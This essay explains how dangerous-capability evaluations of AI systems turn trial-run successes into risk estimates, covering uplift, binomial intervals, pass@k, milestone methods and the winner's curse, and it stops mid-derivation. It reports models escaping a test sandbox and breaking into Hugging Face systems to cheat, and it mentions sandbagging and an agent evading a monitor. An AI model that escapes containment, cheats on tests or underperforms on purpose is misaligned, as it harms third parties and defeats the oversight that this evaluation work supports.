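# Estimating dangerous AI capability from successful trial runs, and the risk of overestimating it

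## What a trial run shows and what a risk estimate claims

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that would cause serious harm outside the laboratory, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent research groups also run them. Companies and governments base some of their release decisions on the results, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts. These decisions determine who gets access to a model and what protections come with it.

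Suppose an evaluator builds a copy of a small firm's network, tells a model to steal a file from the innermost server, and runs the test ten times. The model gets the file in three runs. This shows that the model can sometimes do the task, at least on that copy, but not that three in ten real break-ins would succeed. A planner who has to decide how much protection is needed can't conclude much about harm without also knowing how many people would try, how many of them would have got in without the model, and how much the owner would lose.

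### The terms

A *trial run* is one attempt by an AI system, or by a person using it, at a defined task under test conditions. Anthropic similarly calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". It runs several trials because a model's output varies from one to the next. The *success rate* is the probability that one attempt succeeds under stated conditions. If three out of ten trial runs succeed, 30% is only an estimate of that probability.

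*Capability* is what a system can do when it, or its user, tries. *Propensity* is how often it does something without being asked to. Writing working attack code on request takes only capability, while attacking a system outside the assignment shows propensity as well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a case with both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

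*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability tests, which identify a hazard, from propensity tests, which help judge how likely the hazard is to cause harm. In practice, capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports measurements of four propensities, including risk aversion, and finds that the performance of systems with similar capabilities varied predictably with their propensities. On some tasks, reckless and overcautious systems both fail, while a system in between succeeds. A success rate that an evaluator reads as pure capability therefore partly reflects propensity.

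*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full capability through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old but still strong example. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

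*Uplift* is the difference a system makes to what people achieve, compared with the same people without it. If 5% of novices finish a task with a search engine and 8% finish it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is three percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for three conditions in every uplift study: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition is there to catch cases in which the human merely relays the model's output. They express the result as a ratio,

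U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI,

so that a value of 1 means the AI adds nothing. Where people alone could not do the task at all, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for the closest scrutiny.

Although the ratio allows comparison between very different tasks, it doesn't show the size of the change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but over a thousand attempts the first adds 40 successes and the second adds 400. An infinite U might mean only that the success rate rose from zero to one in a thousand. To estimate harm, the planner needs the difference between the two success rates, and so needs both rates.

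### Five links from a test to a harm

Between the three successful runs and a statement about harm lies a chain of inference:

1. A recorded success: a grader, human or automatic, marks the run as passed.
2. A real success: the system did what the evaluator meant to measure.
3. A success rate: the probability of a real success per attempt, under test conditions.
4. A success rate in the field: the same probability for real users against real targets.
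5. Added harm: the damage beyond what would have happened without the system.

The idea of such a chain comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane argued that each step from a performance to a conclusion about the person needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's account to machine learning, where the chain runs from a score to a general claim about a task, then to claims beyond the test, and then to a decision. Broader claims depend on more conditions and need more evidence. Even a very careful measurement of the success rate in the copied network therefore cannot make up for guessing about real networks.

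*Recorded and real success* can differ because graders check only part of what a system produces. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of a grader that confirms a script runs but doesn't check the state in which the script leaves the computer, so the score is no evidence about that state. In the network test, a grader that only checks for the stolen file would pass a model that found a stray copy in an open folder. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user. AISI warns that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task, so that the pass rate alone understates what the agent can do.

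The main problem in estimating a success rate from real successes is the small number of runs. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The rate is also specific to the test conditions, including the scaffolding, the time limit and the particular network.

The inference becomes much weaker when it moves from the test to the field. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. An evaluator can expect about the same score on further questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. Test tasks are proxies, and in biology and similar fields they have to be, because testing the real task would be dangerous and unethical. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first check whether a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks they held back, and only then extend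 its results to the task of concern.

Bengio and colleagues find that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. They call the wider problem an "evaluation gap": performance before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk. In one of their examples, an agent's code worked, but people would have had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

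This is good evidence about ordinary work but weaker evidence about attacks. The gap for harmful tasks could be smaller than the gap for office work, because attackers don't need tidy documentation, or larger, because they have to deal with defenders who notice and respond, and a copied network may have no such defenders. The simulated cyberattacks that evaluators now run on practice networks are more direct evidence about this gap. Barnett and Thiergart add that performance can also be higher in real settings than in a test, because the proxy was too narrow or because attackers try approaches the evaluators didn't think of.

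A successful run sets a lower bound on what the system can do, but the seven failed runs don't set an upper bound, since better elicitation might have turned them into successes, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given task, because results are sensitive to prompts and test examples. They also cite experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations, known as sandbagging. Failed runs are still some evidence of a system's limits. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse by people, as opposed to a system acting on its own, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers are. It is plausible that evaluators are better than amateurs, but much less so that they are better than a state.

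### From success in the field to added harm

A higher success rate in the field still does not necessarily lead to harm. CSIS compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder that leads up to a gate. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and a model may add a few more. Whether the actor then reaches the gate depends on which rungs are still missing. For example, an actor who gets an explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. The same model can therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal and a novice hardly at all.

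Many published scores do not estimate real-world risk, and the better papers acknowledge this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison of plans from groups with and without access to a model, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts rated the plans, and the most worrying uplift appeared in the radiological scenarios. The paper cautions that such uplift does not show that a plan was executable or that anyone attempted it. *FUSE* (2026), another evaluation framework, multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model complies with by the average severity of its answers. A model that complies with a tenth of the requests, at an average severity of 6 points, scores 0.6 points per request. The points come from a grading scale, and *FUSE* explicitly does not present the score as a calibrated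 probability of real-world harm.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out what a full estimate needs. Their organisation, SaferAI, models the risk of misuse from four quantities: the number of actors who try, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimate each one without AI first, as a baseline, and then with it. The number of actors times the attempts per actor gives the total number of attempts, and if that total and the damage per success stay the same,

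added harm = attempts × change in success probability × harm per success.

In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year on firms of a certain kind, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. If a model raises the success rate in the field to 5%, the added harm is 100 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $3 million a year. A planner who instead used the 30% success rate from the test runs would have predicted 100 × 0.28 × $1 million, or $28 million a year.

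The number of attempts may itself change, however. Murray and colleagues name two reasons: AI can draw in less skilled people who would not otherwise have tried, and it can let each attacker work faster. Write N₀ and N₁ for the attempts without and with AI, p₀ and p₁ for the success probabilities, and D for the harm per success. Then

added harm = (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × D = N₀(p₁ − p₀)D + (N₁ − N₀)p₁D.

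The term with N₀(p₁ − p₀) is the simple formula, and the other term is the harm from additional attempts. If attempts in the example rise from 100 to 300, successes rise from 2 to 15 and the added harm is $13 million, of which $10 million comes from the extra attempts. So a planner who holds attempts fixed can leave out most of the added harm, even while badly overstating the success probability. D can also change, for instance if a model helps criminals extract larger ransoms. p₁ can fall below p₀ if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

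When a system causes harm unprompted, there are no attackers to count, and Murray and colleagues note that the baseline without AI does not apply in the usual way. The system's propensity to act harmfully then replaces the attackers' decisions in the estimate. The number of attempts is the number of occasions on which the system could act harmfully, multiplied by the share of those occasions on which it does.

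### Overestimation and deliberate caution

A prediction is an overestimate if it is higher than the outcome observers later record. The planner who predicted $28 million in a year when the model added $3 million overestimated. This can be established only if someone wrote down a number. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a "significant" rise is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages gives reason for a review if the yearly figures do not change. Even a numerical forecast may be hard to judge from a single outcome, since a 10% chance of an attack is consistent with a year in which none occurs. And if a developer responds to a forecast by blocking the dangerous use, a following year without attacks may be the result of the block, so the forecast has to specify which safeguards it assumes.

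Deliberate caution is different from overestimating a risk. A planner may believe that the chance of a disaster is 2% and prepare as though it were 10%, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for similar caution in designing uplift studies. They consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies were not predicting that novices would succeed, so an absence of attacks would not show that they had overestimated the risk.

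When a risk estimate multiplies several factors, it is easy to pass on a cautious figure as a best guess. An analyst who doubles the number of attempts, the change in success probability and the harm per success, each to be on the safe side, ends up with eight times the harm. A reader who sees only the product cannot tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much is margin. It is better to state the estimate and the margin separately.

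Overestimating and underestimating risk both do harm. Too high an estimate leads to restrictions that don't improve safety, and these can hinder defenders. CSIS reports that after the intrusion by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Overestimates probably also damage credibility, though this is harder to document, since people who have heard several false alarms have less reason to listen to the next warning.

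If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add restrictions after it discovers the mistake. But if it has published the model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run the model, anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them.

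## What a few successes say about a success rate

In the network test described above, the model stole the file in three runs out of ten. The usual way to get from such a count to a success rate is the binomial model, which treats runs as tosses of one biased coin: every run succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and no run affects another. The probability of exactly s successes in n runs is then

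P(s) = C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s runs out of n. With p = 0.3, an evaluator gets exactly three successes in ten runs about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases the same model, tested in the same way, produces a different count.

### Three successes in ten, and none in ten

If a model succeeds in three of ten trials, the natural point estimate of its success rate is 30%, because that rate makes the result most likely. For a range, evaluators can use the exact interval that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare. For three successes in ten, this 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

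That range is very wide for a planner. In the earlier example, attackers made 100 attempts a year, 2% succeeded without AI, and each success cost $1 million. Even if real networks behaved exactly like the copy and the number of attempts stayed the same, the added harm could be from about $5 million to $63 million a year. A hundred runs with 30 successes would narrow the interval to 21% to 40%.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the estimate after s successes in n runs is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in ten runs give an estimate of 4/12, or 33%, with a 95% probability that the rate lies between 11% and 61%. The estimate is above 30% because the uniform prior has an average of 50% and pulls the result towards it, an effect called shrinkage. That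 average means the prior puts the chance of a successful break-in at one half before any run, which is far from neutral for a task that most models fail. An evaluator with good reason to think success is rare should choose a different prior and report that choice.

If all ten runs fail, the point estimate is 0%, but the exact interval extends to 31%. The uniform prior gives an estimate of 1/12, or about 8%, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%. Ten failures are weak evidence of safety, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs with no successes.

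The two intervals overlap between 7% and 31%, so a model with three successes isn't necessarily more capable than a model with none. If both had a true success rate of 15%, an evaluator would see no successes in about 20% of ten-run tests and exactly three in about 13%.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

How much a success rate matters depends on how often an attacker can try and what a failure costs. Evaluators use two measures for this. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and share one rate p,

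pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, pass@5 is about 83% and pass^5 about 0.24%.

pass@k fits an attacker who can retry cheaply and needs only one success, such as a criminal who tests malware on his own computer until it works. pass^k fits a harm that requires an unbroken series of successes. An AI agent that has to get past a monitor every time it acts is an example, if one detection ends the operation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. They were measuring useful software work, and for a dangerous task the labels swap.

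The uncertainty about p makes both measures uncertain too. Over the interval from 7% to 65%, pass@5 ranges from 29% to more than 99%, and pass^5 from about one in a million to 12%.

An evaluator can also estimate both measures without first settling on a value of p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimators for c successes in N runs:

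pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(N, k).

These formulas give the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). Ten runs contain 252 groups of five. If three of the ten runs succeed, 21 of those groups contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. No group of five can contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is zero, although the true value may be higher.

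The earlier 83% differs from the 92% because it treats the observed share as the true rate, which biases the estimate. On average, this makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high. Ten runs are too few for either figure to be precise, and the estimators can't be used for pass@50 with fewer than fifty runs.

### Repeated attempts on the same target

The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts with a single shared success rate, and extrapolating with it can badly overstate risk when that assumption is false. Suppose 30% of firms have a flaw the model can always exploit and the other 70% have none. One attempt on a randomly chosen firm succeeds 30% of the time, just as it would if every firm had a 30% chance of being breached. For ten attempts on that firm, the formula predicts a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The true chance is still 30%, because nine more attempts on a firm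 without the flaw would also fail.

Ten attempts on ten different, randomly chosen firms have a 97% chance of at least one success, so the formula is right for a criminal looking for any victim. But it greatly exaggerates the danger from a spy who wants one company's designs.

Real tasks usually lie between these extremes. Whenever success rates differ between targets, the single-rate formula overestimates pass@k, because attempts on the easy targets succeed early and most of the later attempts go to the hard ones. It also underestimates pass^k, because attempts on the easy targets succeed every time.

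Both errors are large in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that success rate, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt score would have predicted that retries add about 54 percentage points, but they added fewer than 19.

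Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training on business tasks. Single-attempt success rose in all five business settings they tested, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. With five attempts per task, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost disappeared. They interpret this to mean that the training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, a newer model with a higher single-attempt score may help an attacker who gets only one attempt much more than one who can make many.

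### Variation between runs and between tasks

To measure how much a score depends on luck, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. They tested each model with two scaffolds and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word), and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly.

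In one of their examples, two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). One run then planned to search for a piece of code in a particular file, while the other planned to search the whole directory. The run that searched the single file ended with a broken program, and the other repaired the program correctly. Such early differences probably matter more in longer tasks, where they have more time to grow.

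These scores are averages over 500 tasks, and their standard deviation between evaluations was typically 1.5 percentage points. Dangerous-capability tests often have far fewer tasks, which makes their scores vary more. With ten similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about seven times as large, or roughly 11 points.

More runs reduce this kind of luck. They do not help with the luck of which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two with a hierarchical model, in which runs belong to tasks and each task has its own success rate. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score is

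(τ² + w/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run on a given task. Raising N shrinks only the part that contains w, while raising M shrinks everything.

One illustration uses 20 invented tasks, each with a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 20 runs per task. An analyst who treats all 400 runs as independent gets a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, nearly three times as large. The 2.5-point figure would be about right for 400 different tasks with one run each.

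The copied network in the opening example is a single task, so M is 1 and τ² cannot be estimated. The interval from 7% to 65% accounts for chance variation in the ten runs on that network, but not for differences between networks. If the planner cares about firms in general, attacking ten different networks once each would be more informative than attacking one network ten times, provided the ten networks resembled those of the firms at risk. It would also cost more, which is probably why evaluators often repeat runs on the environments they already have.

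Data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggest that tasks do differ a lot. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian of cases in which a model attempted the same task several times. In 83% of these cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

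Such agreement can arise because the tasks are easy or impossible for the model, or because runs launched together share an accidental fault, such as a broken server. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches. This is weak evidence against shared faults, since in simulations the test detected a moderate amount of extra agreement at most 13% of the time. An evaluator can guard against such faults by spreading the runs over several days and machines.

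### Predicting a thousand attempts from ten

Attackers may be able to make far more attempts than evaluators. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n runs per task generally do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same pattern of successes in n runs but have different pass@k values at larger k.

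Suppose an evaluator knows that 70% of targets survive ten attempts. If every target is equally hard, only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, survive a hundred attempts. If 30% always fall and the rest never do, as in the example of firms with and without a flaw, 70% survive. A bound in Singh and Singh's paper shows that no mixture of targets can give a share outside these limits. Counting how many targets fell once, twice or every time usually narrows the range, but often not by enough.

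A success rate can be too low to show up in the test but high enough to matter later. A target that falls on average once in 200 attempts will survive ten attempts 95% of the time, so the test usually can't distinguish it from one that never falls. Over a thousand attempts, the probability that it falls at least once is above 99%. Extrapolation can therefore also understate risk if the evaluator takes ten failures to mean that a target can't be breached.

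Singh and Singh used older public results in which Llama 3 models attempted each task 10,000 times. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per task could have concluded about the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and task set, the highest share consistent with the data ranged from 1.5 times the lowest to more than 2,600 times the lowest. The larger model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 competitive programming problems. Its success rate on some of these may have been very low rather than zero, but a forecast that assumed the same modest rate for every problem would have predicted success on nearly all of them.

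Forecasters can get a single number by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates, and the resulting forecast may be accurate. Singh and Singh do not object to such forecasts, but ask forecasters to report them beside the full range of values the runs allow. They report results using both the observed success rates and smoothed rates, which give even a task with no recorded success a rate slightly above zero. With smoothed rates, a common forecasting model understated the share of problems left unsolved in one school mathematics set by a factor of at least 85.

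### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Some tasks are so hard for a model that an evaluator may never see a complete success. At a true rate of 1 in 400, a hundred runs all fail 78% of the time. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of fallbacks for this situation in 2024, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, then tested. The procedure runs as follows:

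1. The evaluator runs the whole task several times. If any run succeeds, the share of successes is the estimate.
2. If every run fails, the evaluator divides the task into *milestones*, steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier steps are already done and records how often it passes. The product of these shares is the estimate for the whole task.
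3. If the agent never passes a milestone, an expert helps it, a method called *expert best-of-N*. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator draws N possible actions from the model and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. The expert picks the first one likely to make progress. If it stands in position i, the expert has supplied log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and the evaluator multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)).

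Testing each milestone separately gives a more precise estimate than running the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in 20, so it completes the whole task one time in 400. In a hundred complete runs, about 95 end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. A hundred attempts at each milestone provide equal data on both, and the variance of the estimated success rate for the whole task is about 9.5 times lower. The total work is similar because each attempt covers only part of the task.

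Lower variance doesn't help if the estimate is centred on the wrong value. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, mostly puzzles requiring calculation and programming. They used GPT-4o and, for the easier tasks, GPT-3.5, both long since surpassed. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the method worked well, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on only one task.

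Højmark and colleagues then counted any run that ended with the right answer as a success, which is closer to what matters in an attack. By this measure, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it. On a five-step scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39%, while 79% of complete runs ended with the right answer. Agents had reached the goal by routes the milestones did not include, even though the tasks had been chosen because their steps depended strongly on one another. The method would probably underestimate the rate even more for an attack on a real network, which has many more ways in, and for newer models that are better at finding them.

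Expert best-of-N did even worse. Its estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were too low on every task. The formula is the cause, because even when the expert accepts the first action, the factor for that step is 1/(1 × 2), or one half. An agent that takes ten easy steps, each of which it would almost always get right on its own, therefore gets an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for safety decisions and suggest that evaluators borrow from the statistical methods engineers use to estimate rare failures.

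Treating retries as independent tends to overstate the risk, while multiplying the success rates of milestones tends to understate it. An evaluator who does both can't assume that the errors cancel, because their sizes are unrelated.

### What forty failures can support

The extreme case for the milestone method is a test in which the agent passes no milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines one such result from Phuong and colleagues. The task had four milestones, and two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every one. Phuong and colleagues had calculated that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* considers a *campaign*, in which the agent keeps trying, and finds that the chance of success depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

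The calculation starts from the highest milestone success rate consistent with the forty failures. If the agent passed each milestone with probability p, it would fail forty times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5%, for 97.5% confidence, gives p = 8.8%. The agent would then pass all four milestones in a row with probability p⁴, about 1 in 16,600.

If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row to finish. If each try at a milestone counts as one attempt, such a streak can start at B − 3 points in B attempts. The probability of finishing is therefore at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among the B attempts, and the probability of finishing stays below 1% for only up to 10 attempts.

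| What a failure erases | Attempts covered by a 1% risk bound | How the risk grows while it is small |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | In proportion to B |
| Only the attempt itself | 10 | Roughly in proportion to B⁴ |

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure makes a large difference. At the same milestone rate of 8.8%, an agent that kept its progress would finish the task within 169 attempts with a probability above 99.9%. The gap grows with longer campaigns and tighter bounds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures, with no successes, an evaluator needs to show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task carry a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The number is about 1,200 if failure erases all progress. If progress survives, it is about 16 million, far more than any realistic test could include.

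Real attacks can resemble either case. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually keep using it after the next step fails. But if the failure raises an alarm and the owner resets the system, the intruder has to start again. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should use the bound of ten attempts, because the larger figure depends on the defender noticing the failure.

Even that bound depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the test does not check. This assumption is that the agent's success rate from each prepared state is at least as high as its success rate whenever it reaches that milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. An agent could do better in real use than from the prepared state if its earlier work leaves it with useful notes, or if it learns from failed attempts. The calculation also assumes that every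 route passes through the milestones, an assumption that failed on most of the tasks Højmark and colleagues tested.

A shared cause can also invalidate the bound. Suppose that 5% of campaigns start with a prompt that makes every attempt succeed, and that every attempt fails in the rest. If each milestone is tested with a fresh prompt each time, its measured success rate is 5%. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 0.25%, but 5% of campaigns get through both. The true risk is twenty times higher than the formula predicts because the agent needs to pass every milestone, and a prompt that works for one works for them all. Dependence had the opposite effect with repeated attempts on one target, where it made the true risk lower than predicted.

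## Why the best results overstate capability

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose one prompt, one set of tools and one task in advance and counted every run. Evaluators often try several versions of a test instead and report the one with the highest success rate. That rate is too high on average, even if they recorded every run correctly.

Suppose an evaluator attacks the copied network with ten *configurations* of a model, each a different combination of prompt and tools, and gives each configuration ten runs. Every configuration has a true success rate of 30%. A typical one succeeds three times, but the best of the ten succeeds 5.3 times on average, a rate of 53%. If the evaluator tests that configuration again, its expected success rate is 30%, because its lead over the others was due to chance.

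The overestimate grows with the number of configurations tested and shrinks with the number of runs per configuration. The best of thirty equally good configurations scores 61% on average. With ten configurations and a hundred runs each, the best scores about 37%.

### Related effects with different names

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the next time, because chance contributed to them. It requires no decision, and it affects low results as well as high ones. In the example, the worst configuration records about 10% on average, and it too returns to 30% in a new test.

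The term *winner's curse* comes from auctions. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) cites a 1971 petroleum engineering article by Capen and colleagues on competitive bidding. When several companies bid for the same drilling rights, nobody knows how much oil is there, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner may lose money. In 1984 Harrison and March described a similar disappointment among managers, which they called postdecision surprise.

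*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a bias that arises even without rival bidders. When one decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The evaluator with ten configurations is in this position. Many recent papers also call this bias the winner's curse.

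The overestimate is smaller when the options differ more in true value. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report simulated choices among three options. They measure both the overestimate and the gaps between options in standard deviations of the random error in each estimate. When the options were equally good, the winning estimate was too high by 0.85 on average. With gaps of one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the overestimate was 0.54, and the decision-maker chose correctly 73% of the time. Their original article had reported that overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error. With gaps of three standard deviations, the overestimate fell to 0.07. In a ten-run test of configurations that succeed around 30% of the time, one standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, so neighbouring configurations would have to differ by more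 than 40 points for luck to have so little effect.

In a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the configuration with the most successes is still a sensible one to pick, and only its recorded score is too optimistic. He also points out that the bias persists when an analyst makes many separate choices and averages the results. Suppose an evaluator runs two equally good configurations ten times each on each of twenty tasks and keeps the better score for each task. If every true success rate is 30%, the kept scores will average about 38%, with a standard error below three points. Adding more tasks would lower the standard error but leave the average too high.

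### Where selection enters a test

Elicitation consists largely of trying out prompts and tools, so most evaluators select the best results at that stage. A developer may also test several *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved during training) and report the highest score. Some evaluators drop the tasks on which every attempt failed and average over the rest. When a report describes a single impressive run, someone has usually picked it from many. Authors and journalists then choose which results to publicise, and an alarming success gets more attention than a failure.

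These choices multiply, so five prompts, three sets of tools and four checkpoints make 60 configurations. If each has a true success rate of 30% and is run ten times, the best observed rate will be 65% on average. A reader who sees only that result can't correct for the selection without knowing about the other 59 configurations.

Selection can also make a system look too safe. A developer might test ten safeguards ten times each and adopt the one with the fewest failures. If every safeguard actually fails 30% of the time, the chosen one will, on average, fail in only about 10% of its tests. Similarly, an evaluator who prefers to report a low capability score can get one by choosing among configurations or stopping the search early.

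### Results that pass a significance test

Many researchers treat a result as a finding only if it is *statistically significant*, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result that large or larger less than 5% of the time. This rule selects large estimates even when there is only one option. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the resulting exaggeration *type M* (magnitude) *error*. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

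One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people, which found that 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so only a difference above 6.5 points could be statistically significant. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below one point. Gelman and Carlin calculate that even if it were a full point, significant results from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would point in the wrong direction. If the true difference were 0.1 points, significant results would overstate it 77-fold on average.

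Small uplift studies carry the same risk. In the earlier example, access to a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 8%. With 100 people in each group, an estimated uplift has to reach almost seven points to be significant, more than twice the true uplift of three points. Only about 14% of such studies would find a significant difference, and the significant estimates would average between eight and nine points.

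Larger samples solve most of this problem because they increase a study's *power*, the probability that it finds a significant result if the effect is real. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below 50%. The average exaggeration is only 12% at 80% power, and it would be about 3% at the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want for uplift studies. These figures assume that the true effect is as large as the researchers expected when they chose the sample size.

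### How far to shrink an extreme result

The right amount of shrinkage towards the average depends on how much of the variation between results is real. Suppose the true success rates θ of different configurations follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The observed rate y is θ plus a normal error with variance σ². Given y, the probability density of θ is proportional to

exp[−(y − θ)²/2σ² − (θ − m)²/2τ²].

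The density is highest where (y − θ)/σ² = (θ − m)/τ². Solving for θ gives

estimate = m + w(y − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

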